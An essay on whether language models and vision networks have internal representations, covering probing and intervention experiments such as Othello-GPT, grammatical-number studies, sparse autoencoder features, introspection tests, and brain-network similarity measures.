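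An intervention tests whether the network relies on the information. The researcher erases or overwrites part of an activation, or shifts it in some direction, and then runs the remaining layers. If the model now continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are", something she changed affected the choice of verb. If the verb stays the same, the result is less informative, because the network may hold the same information in two places. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same moment, where the lightning was a cause even though the house would have burned down without it.

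### Harding's criteria

Harding does not offer a new theory of representation. She takes conditions that many philosophers already accept and turns them into experiments. She divides a network at some layer into an earlier part, which produces the activations, and a later part, which processes them. She also specifies a task, with a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

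1. **Information.** A probe can predict the property from the activations.
2. **Use.** The output gets worse if an experimenter removes the information about the property and leaves everything else unchanged.
3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation can be wrong about an input. It is wrong if moving it towards the correct label, and leaving everything else unchanged, improves the output.

It is hard to intervene on one property and leave everything else unchanged. Harding gives an example with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Given "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT correctly assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". Suppose researchers erase the information about grammatical number from an activation, and BERT then gives the two forms about the same probability. They would conclude that BERT had been using that information. But the same activation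 may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, and the intervention may have scrambled that too. If BERT could no longer identify which noun was the subject, the researchers would have attributed the change to the wrong property.

Harding's control condition addresses this: experimenters should also train probes for other properties and check that the intervention barely changes what those probes predict. Here, a probe for number might go from 95% confidence in "singular" to 50%, raising its uncertainty from 0.29 bits to 1 bit, while a probe for grammatical structure should give the same analysis as before.

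Strictly, the control has to cover every other property and every probe that could plausibly stand in for how the later layers extract information. Nobody can check them all, so Harding suggests training several probes for each property and treating them as a sample. She accepts that this makes representation a matter of degree, and that the threshold for counting a state as a representation depends on what one wants to explain.

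### Yetman's conditions and the look-up table

Yetman proposes four conditions. He thinks they are jointly sufficient for representation and does not say whether each is necessary. A system's internal state represents some feature if:

1. the state carries information about the feature;
2. the system can exploit that information;
3. exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature;
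4. the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

These conditions largely overlap with Harding's first two criteria, but none corresponds to her third. Yetman also rejects Shea's link between correct representation and success. Someone who holds a compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost with an accurate map, but it is still a map of the town. He therefore requires robust behaviour, whether or not it succeeds. This makes the conditions easier to test but removes the obvious way to tell when a state is wrong.

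Yetman uses the conditions to argue against the rival hypothesis that an LLM represents nothing and only looks up memorised answers in an enormous table. A model that relied on a table should fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Yetman cites two early studies, both from 2022, in which models did not fail on such inputs.

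In the first, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired colour names with RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. All the examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. Because the model might have memorised such pairs from the internet, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, which gave the names new codes but kept the relations between colours. The model then scored 36%, compared with a baseline of 13% when names and codes were paired at random.

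A look-up table of memorised pairs would have done worse on the rotated codes, so the relations between colours must have helped. The scores were low partly because only an exact match counted, so "wine" for "dark red" was an error. But the study tested only behaviour, and Yetman himself argues that behaviour alone never establishes a representation. He imagines a driver collecting her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may get there with a map, by trying every road, or by a rule such as taking every second right turn. Similarly, even if the network isn't using a look-up table, it may be following simple rules, and researchers have to look inside it to exclude them.

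### Flipping a square in Othello-GPT

The second study, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), did examine its network's internal states. The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello, all played with random legal moves. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the discs already on the board. The transformer received only lists of squares, such as E3 or F4, with no information about the board or the rules.

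The trained model's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time, compared with less than 7% before training. Li and colleagues then trained a model on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on ordinary games, although a table of memorised training games would not have included any from the missing quarter.

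Their best probes misread 1.7% of squares, against about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. For the intervention, they took 1,000 positions and altered the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. This changed which moves should be legal. They compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. There were 2.68 errors on average without the intervention and 0.12 with it. In a second set of positions, which no legal game could reach and whose continuations the model therefore could not have memorised, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

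Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got the same effect more simply after finding the directions for "mine" and "yours". Adding a single vector at each layer flipped a square and cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the same basic result in seven language models they trained on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that needs no labelled positions, and they learned very similar features.

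The model apparently uses some shortcuts alongside the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet when they flipped squares in end games, the predicted moves still changed to match, with only 0.112 errors on average.

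When Li and colleagues changed a square in one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer tended to change it back, so they had to repeat the intervention in every later layer. Geiger and colleagues suggested that a system's tendency to correct a state is a reason to say the state was wrong. Othello-GPT seems to do something like this, but a less interesting explanation is that later layers also receive unaltered activations from earlier moves and simply compute the square again.

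Flipping a square shows that the model uses the board to predict moves, but not that it could use the board for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a trained model has to adapt to new tasks whose answers depend only on the underlying state. In Othello, one such task might be to say which player has more discs. A model that has learned the board should need few examples and should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position.

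### Probes for truth

If LLMs have an internal state for whether a statement is true, it would be useful for detecting lies as well as for philosophy. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann looked for such a state in LLaMA 30B, a model from early 2023. According to Yetman, they trained probes on its activations for six sets of true and false statements, and the probes distinguished true from false with 72% to 97% accuracy. But when they tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. This happened even when the training set included all the un-negated versions and some other negated statements.

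Scores below chance suggest that a probe has found a systematic property other than truth. For example, it might have learned whether a statement mentions things that usually go together. It would then classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, so it would do well on plain statements and badly on negated ones. Harding's control condition would not help unless somebody had already thought of that property and trained a probe for it.

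Yetman replies that such a state still carries information about truth indirectly, just as cells in the visual cortex respond most directly to patterns on the retina but still help the brain find out about objects. This is a fair point about information, but the brain has later stages that use those patterns as signs of objects. The probes gave no evidence that LLaMA had later stages that used this state as a sign of truth.

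Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that a state should meet four standards to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. A state that treats a statement and its negation alike is not coherent, however accurate it is on plain statements. The model is old, so the result is weak evidence about current LLMs, but it still shows that a probe can score 97% on the test its designers had in mind and fail on a different one.

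### When the model gets the verb wrong

If a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", either an internal state wrongly marked the subject as plural, or the state was right and a later step failed. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) in effect tested which of these happens in an LSTM, a type of language model that predates the transformer and passes a running summary of the text from each word to the next.

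Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to predict from a language model's internal states whether the verb should be singular or plural. The most successful probe was correct 91% of the time in sentences where the model went on to prefer the right verb, but only 65% of the time where the model preferred the wrong one. The researchers then looked at sentences with a misleading noun, such as "cabinets", three words after the subject. When the model preferred the wrong verb in these sentences, the probes' accuracy fell below 50% after that noun. The researchers concluded that the states no longer contained any information about number. But with only two options, a probe that scores below 50% predicts the wrong number more often than the right one. If the shortfall was more than noise, the states seem to have misrepresented the number rather than lost information about it.

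The problem also began earlier than one might expect. In the failures, the probes were already less accurate at the subject itself, before the model had reached the misleading noun. So Giulianelli and colleagues intervened at that point. They paused the model after the subject, shifted its activations slightly in the direction that made the probe's answer more correct, and let it continue. The test set had 41 real sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, which gives the following approximate counts:

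| Sentences | Right verb before | Right verb after | Wrong verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 real | 78.1% | 85.4% | 9 before, 6 after |
| 369 nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% | 108 before, 90 after |

Correcting the state therefore sometimes corrects the verb, and by Harding's criterion the model misrepresented the subject in those sentences. But the seven-point improvement comes from only about three sentences, and most of the errors remained. The shift may have been too small to correct the state fully, or the fault in the other sentences may have been elsewhere. As a rough control, Giulianelli and colleagues checked that the intervention barely changed how well the model predicted other words.

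A model can also fail to use information that its internal state encodes. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studies a model that had to predict the suffixes of Basque words. Probes showed that even when the model predicted the wrong suffix, its state largely encoded the information it needed, so the failure was in later processing.

Transformers also rely on internal information about grammatical number. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), erasing this information from BERT's activations made the model worse at subject-verb agreement. According to a review, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), accuracy fell closely in line with the amount of information lost. BERT encoded number differently for nouns and verbs, and passed the information from one to the other through its intermediate layers.

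That finding helps researchers decide whether a pattern stands for a plural subject or for a plural verb to come. If a network has one state for the noun and another for the verb, researchers can often tell them apart by where each state occurs and what changes it. The distinction matters for interpreting *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which describes interventions on six models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. When a model was about to write "is", "are", "was" or "were", the intervention reflected its activation across the boundary between singular and plural, and the model wrote the wrong form. But the altered activation came at the very end of processing, so it could easily stand for the coming verb rather than the subject.

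These experiments on transformers turn correct answers into errors. They are good evidence that the networks use the internal states, but a test of misrepresentation has to turn errors into correct answers, as the LSTM experiment did.

### Features from dictionary learning

A probe can find only properties that researchers chose in advance, whereas dictionary learning starts from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. It computes a strength for every entry, keeps the largest few dozen or so, and reconstructs the activation from those. Researchers call the entries features and interpret each one by looking at the texts in which it is active.

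Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used this method to trace the plural through Pythia-70M, a very small LLM. They found features that were active on plural nouns and later features that promoted plural verbs. They measured the effect on 367 pairs of verb forms, because a feature might favour "has" over "have" for reasons unrelated to number. Removing the plural features from a subject such as "men" made the model produce singular verbs. The singular features had much less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks only the plural and treats a noun without the mark as singular. They got similar results with two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

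An erasure experiment can change the information in a model's internal state instead of removing it. Harding's example assumes that a model without information about number will give "waves" and "wave" similar probabilities. But if a model marks only plurals, its later layers process an unmarked noun as singular, so erasing the mark changes the noun's represented number from plural to singular.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they added it after phrases such as "The dogs that the cat sees". By the usual standard, this effect would make the feature part of how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. But without this intervention, the feature's strength at that point depended on "cat", not "dogs", so the model wasn't using it for this agreement. An artificial change can show that later layers are able to respond to a feature without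 showing that they normally do.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. It is now the best-known feature in a large deployed model, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the evidence. The feature was active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. Other bridges activated it weakly, but it reached its highest levels only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present, so it did not stand for bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then steered the model by fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

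The first two findings are good evidence that the feature carries information about the bridge, and the third shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation. To show that Claude ordinarily relies on the feature, researchers would also want to remove it and see whether Claude gets worse at answering questions about the bridge.

A further difficulty is feature splitting, in which the same activations yield more or fewer features, with finer or coarser distinctions, depending on the experimenter's choices. In Pythia-70M, for example, one of the plural features was specific to people and another to animate things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that researchers need not look for a single true list of features, since biologists also describe one organism at several levels and choose the level that suits their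 question. That is reasonable for explanation in general, but it fits less well with a theory based on function, because training shaped the network without reference to the dictionary. If a feature appears only at some settings, it is hard to see how training could have selected it to do a job.

### Can a model report its own states?

Asking an LLM what it represents works badly for grammar. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares the probabilities that models give to sentences with the same models' answers to questions about those sentences. If a model had special access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a similar model's. The models did not show such access.

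In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters tested whether a model could report a state they had put there. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations. In some trials they then added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in others they added nothing. Sometimes the model reported the injection immediately, then named the concept. This is more surprising than ordinary steering, because the pattern for capital letters might well make a model write about capital letters, but it has no direct connection with the idea of an injection.

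*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detect about 20% of injections, with almost no false alarms. If half the trials contain an injection, the models' reports provide only about 0.11 bits of information per trial about whether there was one. The figure is low because most injections go unreported, although a positive report is strong evidence of an injection.

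In their reply, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment on open models. They considered whether a model might merely infer an injection because the altered activations make the text it is reading improbable. In some of their prompts, the model reads a transcript of such a conversation and judges whether an injection took place. They found that noticing an injection and naming the concept depend on separate mechanisms. Models could often tell that something was unusual but then made up what it was.

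If that is right, there may be a state that carries information about a disturbance but very little about its content. A report such as "I detect a thought about bread" would then be more specific than the state behind it supports. The ability to detect these disturbances does at least depend on identifiable parts of the network. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B correctly located an injected concept 48% of the time for a favourable set of concepts. Removing the highest-ranked component reduced this to 25%, and removing the top ten reduced it to 4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top ten reduced the rate only from 69% to 55%.

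### What the experiments leave open

Harding's criterion for misrepresentation comes closest to testing whether a state is wrong, but it relies on the experimenter to choose the task, which determines which outputs are better, and the property the state should be compared with. Harding acknowledges this, and stipulates the task because training optimises an explicit objective, which makes a network's task easier to specify than an organism's. She adds, however, that a model passes through several stages of training with different objectives, and that the task researchers want to explain need not be one it was trained for.

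Suppose a probe decodes "plural" from a model's internal state after "The key to the cabinets", and changing the state to "singular" corrects the verb. By Harding's criterion, the original state misrepresented the number of the subject, "key". But if the state registers the number of the nearest noun, it was correct about "cabinets", and the intervention corrected the verb by making the state incorrect. Testing more sentences could show which noun the state usually tracks, but not which one it is supposed to track.

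People who disagree about what a model's internal states represent, if anything, can accept the same experimental results. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe their approach as behaviourist and deny that an LLM's words refer to anything in the world. Beckmann and Queloz draw on Coelho Mollo and Millière to argue that training gives features the function of representing things, so that a model can apply them wrongly. Yetman thinks LLMs have representations but takes no position on whether they are about the world or only about text.

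The same is true of adjusted and separate theories. Defenders of an adjusted theory would appeal to training to say that the state was wrong about the key. Defenders of a separate theory would have to explain the mistake another way, or deny that there was one, but they would have no reason to dispute that changing the state changed the verb.

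## What comparisons between networks and brains show

Neuroscientists routinely say that patterns of brain activity represent faces, places or sounds. If a network's internal states closely match those patterns, the match could be taken as evidence that the network represents the same things and that one theory covers both. No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers can't compare the two unit by unit. They mostly use one of two methods that avoid this problem.

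### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between activity patterns, as Laakso and Cottrell did with pairs of networks. *Introduction to representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, 2015) lists their work among the method's sources. Researchers could, for example, show pictures of a face, a hand and a house to a person in a brain scanner and to a network, then compare the distances between the brain's activity patterns with the distances between the network's.

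1. They record the activity pattern that each picture produces. Three voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures, might respond to the face with (1, 2, 3), to the hand with (1, 3, 2) and to the house with (3, 2, 1).
2. For each pair of pictures, they calculate a distance, usually 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. The patterns for the face and the hand have a correlation of 0.5, so their distance is 0.5.
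3. They do the same for a layer of the network.
4. They correlate the two lists of distances, often by rank.

| Pair | Brain distance | Rank | Network distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and hand | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Face and house | 2.0 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Hand and house | 1.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 3 |

If m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the rank correlation is

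ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

Brain and network both put the face closest to the hand, but they disagree about which of the two is further from the house.

Real studies use many more pictures. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey* describes a study that compared humans and macaques using 92 pictures, which gives 4,186 pairs. The study examined the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) reports that in both species the patterns for living things separated from those for non-living things, and those for faces from those for body parts.

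A network also has many layers, and the highest score among them is partly due to chance. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) therefore uses one set of pictures to choose the layer and another to calculate its score.

### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts the activity of a neuron or voxel from the activity of a network that receives the same picture. The prediction is usually a weighted sum,

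predicted response = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where each a is the activation of one unit in a chosen layer. Researchers fit b and the weights on some pictures and test the predictions on others. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the best layer's predictions had a typical correlation of 0.95 with recordings from V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, and 0.88 with recordings from IT, after a correction for noise. Earlier layers predicted V4 better than later ones did, and later layers predicted IT better. The network had learned only to classify objects.

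Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and encoding models can disagree. RSA fits no weights, so the features that change the activations most dominate its result. An encoding model fits separate weights for every neuron, so it can pick out information that hardly affects the distances between activation patterns.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues found that the better a network was at categorizing objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in IT (*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, 2014). Later studies found similar matches in humans, for hearing as well as vision. Poldrack also describes an experiment in which Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design pictures that should make particular V4 neurons fire as strongly as possible. When they showed these pictures to monkeys, the neurons fired far more than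 they did for any available natural picture. This result is harder to dismiss as a coincidence than accurate predictions for ordinary photographs, because the designed pictures looked unlike anything in the original data.

### Poldrack's argument from too many possibilities

Poldrack argues that any system that behaves adaptively must have internal states that are systematically related to the structure of the world. Without them, it would have to learn the right response to every possible input separately. If each pixel can take 256 grey values, a picture of only 10 by 10 pixels has 256¹⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with 241 digits, and no animal or network could encounter more than a tiny fraction of them.

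The world produces very few of all the possible pictures, and most of the others look like noise. Physical processes are mostly local, objects remain the same when they move, and large things are made of smaller ones. A system that builds on these regularities can generalise from limited experience. The visual cortex and image networks both do this by combining responses to small patches into responses to larger ones.

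This is a good argument that neither brains nor networks could work as look-up tables, but it doesn't show that their states have content. Some assumptions about the world are built into a network's wiring. For example, a network that applies the same weights to every patch of a picture treats a cat on the left much like a cat on the right, but no state inside it needs to represent the fact that position is irrelevant. The argument also doesn't show which regularities a system uses. For instance, a system might recognise cats by the texture of their fur.

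Poldrack applies tests from Ramsey and Shea to both networks and brains. He accepts that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it, since cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar and few philosophers think they represent it as brains represent the contents of thought. He treats visual states differently mainly because their organisation reflects how the visual world is built up from parts. He adds that a representation should still function when what it represents is absent. Experimenters can make a mouse behave as if it had seen a pattern by stimulating its visual cortex, much as interventions on a network can make it respond to a word or a board position it never received.

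Poldrack explains misrepresentation with a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after changes too slight for people to notice. One could object that the network's state means "gibbon or doctored panda" and is therefore correct. Poldrack replies that we know exactly what the network was trained to do, and by that standard it made an error. This answers the objection for the output, which has a label in training, but not for the hidden states, which have none. The reply also treats training as a source of function. Poldrack is thus defending the first of Coelho Mollo's options, using a version of the existing theories that allows this.

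### Good scores from networks that work differently

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that a network can predict brain activity well and still have little in common with human vision. Similarly, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, even though the two work differently.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can give a network and a brain a high similarity score even when their responses reflect different features of the images. Marin Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, at a location that depended on the category of the object, and the networks learned to classify the photographs by the patch. The researchers then used RSA to test whether the images that produced similar responses in these networks also produced similar responses in macaque inferior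 temporal cortex (IT), which responds to objects. When they put the patches close together for categories that produce similar patterns in IT, and far apart for categories that produce different ones, the scores were about as high as those of networks trained on ordinary photographs. Other arrangements of the patches lowered the scores.

Encoding models have similar problems. Bowers and colleagues report that these models also predicted macaque brain activity much better when the pictures contained the patches, although that work was then unpublished. Even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. Networks whose activations vary along more dimensions tend to predict it better whatever their design, perhaps because the weighted sum can then combine more distinct patterns. Rankings also change with the data. One network scored 0.783 on one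 set of recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and ranked among the ten best, but it scored 0.245 on another set and ranked below 110th.

Bowers and colleagues prefer to test networks with controlled experiments from psychology, in which researchers change one aspect of a picture and measure the effect. If a picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people see a cat. One network classified it as an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its first three answers. In another experiment, researchers either made the outline of a silhouette jagged or rearranged its parts. Networks had more trouble with the jagged outlines than with the rearranged parts, and people showed the opposite pattern. People also find it harder to judge whether one short line is to the left or right of another when a square surrounds the lines, but adding more squares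 makes the task easier again. Standard networks do not show this improvement, which is called "uncrowding".

These networks date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones may not fail in the same ways. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures made errors more like people's, though a large gap remained. The logical point about scores applies regardless of the networks' age.

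Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, add that we should ask what a given network is meant to explain. A network might capture the order of the stages in the visual system without capturing how the brain learns, and nobody thinks its number of units should equal the number of neurons. A network's reliance on texture therefore counts against using it to explain how people categorise objects, but not necessarily against other uses.

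More recent comparisons have had mixed results. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that the match between networks and brains declines as networks become more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. This reverses the trend seen in 2014 and suggests that the best way to classify photographs is no longer the most brain-like one. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), an image network had a moderate overall correlation of 0.55 with people's judgements of which objects are similar. Agreement varied widely across the dimensions behind those judgements, reaching 0.80 on a few.

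### What the scores leave out

Neither method tests the use condition, as *Representation with a capital 'R'* points out. The paper distinguishes what a state encodes from what the system does with that information, and recommends explicitly modeling how later stages read it out.

RSA can almost entirely miss a feature that a network uses. Suppose a network's answer depends on both the shape and the colour of an object. A difference in shape moves the activation by 10 units, and a difference in colour moves it by 1 unit at right angles. Two objects that differ in both are then √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, units apart. If the network had no information about colour, they would be 10 units apart, so RSA could give a nearly perfect match between this network and one that doesn't represent colour.

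*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates the problem using small networks whose tasks the researchers chose. Some features accounted for more of the variation in the activations than others, which made RSA an unreliable guide to which networks computed the same things. Conversely, in a simulation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity*, correlations unrelated to the task outweighed those related to it.

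### Do different networks converge?

Researchers also use these measures to compare networks with one another. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, increasingly capable networks approach a single model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. "Representation" here has the loose machine-learning sense. If the hypothesis were true, it might ease the worry that an LLM's states are only about human accounts of the world, since the world itself would naturally explain the networks' similarity.

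Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two features of large networks inflate the scores. Wide layers look somewhat similar by chance when there are few inputs to compare. Deep networks also offer more pairs of layers, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, found the best score again, and repeated this many times. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceed serves as a threshold, τ, and the corrected score is

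s_corrected = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. One common measure compares all the similarities among the inputs at once. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction, but only 0.45 afterwards. For a measure that compares only each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on an overall arrangement of the inputs.

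*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, the researchers found the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks shared. Agreement on these links also remained after the correction and generally grew with model size. Agreement weakened both locally and globally when the lengths of the links had to match as well. Networks therefore seem to converge on which inputs are related but much less on how far apart they are.

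*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting the best score across layers can itself remove a global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). This suggests that much of the models' similarity comes from a shared design.

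Even perfect convergence between two systems would not determine what their internal states represent. A vision model and a language model may both place dogs near wolves because the animals are alike, or because people photograph and describe them in similar ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that alignment measures cannot distinguish between possible contents like these, and questions whether it makes sense to assess content without reference to a task.

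### The same skull drawn in two ways

Brains evolved, whereas most DNNs learn by gradient descent, and the two processes might produce different kinds of internal organisation. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, tested a similar idea with very small networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a network that calculated the colour of every point from its coordinates. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, and the program mutated and recombined the networks behind them. One of the resulting pictures was a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull, which it did almost exactly.

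The only inputs are the points of the picture, so researchers can display a hidden unit's output at every point as another picture. In the evolved network, these pictures were mostly symmetrical from the early layers on, and different units corresponded to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, they were irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation", again using "representation" in the loose sense. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled because unrelated features affect each other.

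They suspect that training towards a single fixed goal is to blame, rather than gradient descent itself. Two later studies support this caution. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, measured the proportion of weights they could disturb while the picture remained recognisable to an AI judge. For three evolved networks, it was between 0.57 and 0.86. Networks trained by gradient descent reached 0.18 to 0.28 when the researchers repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, and zero with three standard ways of removing connections. The results also depended on having the right number of layers.

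Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead changed the training, rewarding a network both for producing the right picture and for having activations that a second network could easily compress. When the network learned to draw a butterfly, its hidden units matched the butterfly's symmetry much better than those of an ordinary network. With a similar method, a small transformer learning a form of division could solve new problems after about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Gradient descent can therefore produce much tidier networks when training rewards tidiness.

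It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. Some of Kumar and colleagues' behavioural evidence comes from GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, in three trials each. They acknowledge that such failures are harder to find in newer models, but argue that a model can perform perfectly and still have fractured internal representations.

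### Different representations or different theories?

A bat can use the delay of an echo to judge how far away a moth is. Most people cannot, so bats' brains have states with contents that most human brains lack. Yet nobody concludes that bats need their own theory of representation. A state in the bat's brain represents the moth's distance because it depends on that distance, guides the bat's flight and has the function of doing so. The same conditions explain why a state in a human brain represents a face.

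Most of the contrary evidence shows that networks differ from brains in the way that bats differ from people. If a network classifies a picture of a cat with elephant skin by the skin, and a person classifies it by the shape, the two probably represent different properties, but saying so already means applying one theory of representation to both. A fractured network may also have several representational vehicles where an evolved network has one, and existing theories allow for that too.

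Even a perfect match between a network's activity and a brain's would not show that one theory is enough. According to theories that base content on history, two systems with identical activity can differ in what they represent, as with the network that received a trained LLM's weights by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses the human equivalent, Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they would acquire it as he learned from feedback. Comparing activity cannot reveal differences in history, so it cannot show that networks have the history these theories require.

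Evidence for a separate theory would have to concern what gives a state its content, rather than which content it has. Researchers could use an existing theory to assign contents to many states in animals and in networks, then check whether those contents predict how each system handles new inputs, and whether correcting a state that is wrong according to the theory also corrects the behaviour. Suppose the theory worked for animals but failed systematically for networks, while another rule, perhaps one based only on the relations among activations and not on training, worked for networks but not for animals. That would be a strong reason to have two theories. If the new rule worked for both, it would be a reason to revise the theory for animals as well. RSA and encoding models cannot provide this evidence, because both compare activity without first assigning it any content.

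## What scientists mean by representation

Coelho Mollo warns that a separate theory of representation for deep neural networks might undermine the use of cognitive methods on AI. This warning assumes that cognitive science has a notion of representation from which the separate theory would depart. Philosophers' theories share some requirements, above all that a representation can be wrong. But the scientists who record from brains may not have these requirements in mind when they use the word.

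### The survey

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested this by asking researchers to describe invented experiments. They recruited participants through online advertisements and 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked. They analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, out of the 736 people who completed the survey. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists worked in the United States.

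Each participant read four short accounts of a study in which people looked at pictures, mostly of faces and houses. As they looked, an instrument recorded activity in the fusiform face area, a region of the visual cortex known for responding to faces. Participants then rated six descriptions of the activity on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): that it represented the faces, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them, processed them, and was about them.

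Different participants read different versions of three of the accounts. The table gives the share of the variation in all six ratings that the difference between versions explained, and its effect on the "represents" rating alone.

| What differed between versions | Share of variation | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| A single neuron responded, or a whole area | 0.1% or less | None found |
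| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | 3% | Clear for psychologists, uncertain for neuroscientists |
| The activity merely correlated with faces, or also played a part in a wider network | 0.2% | None found |

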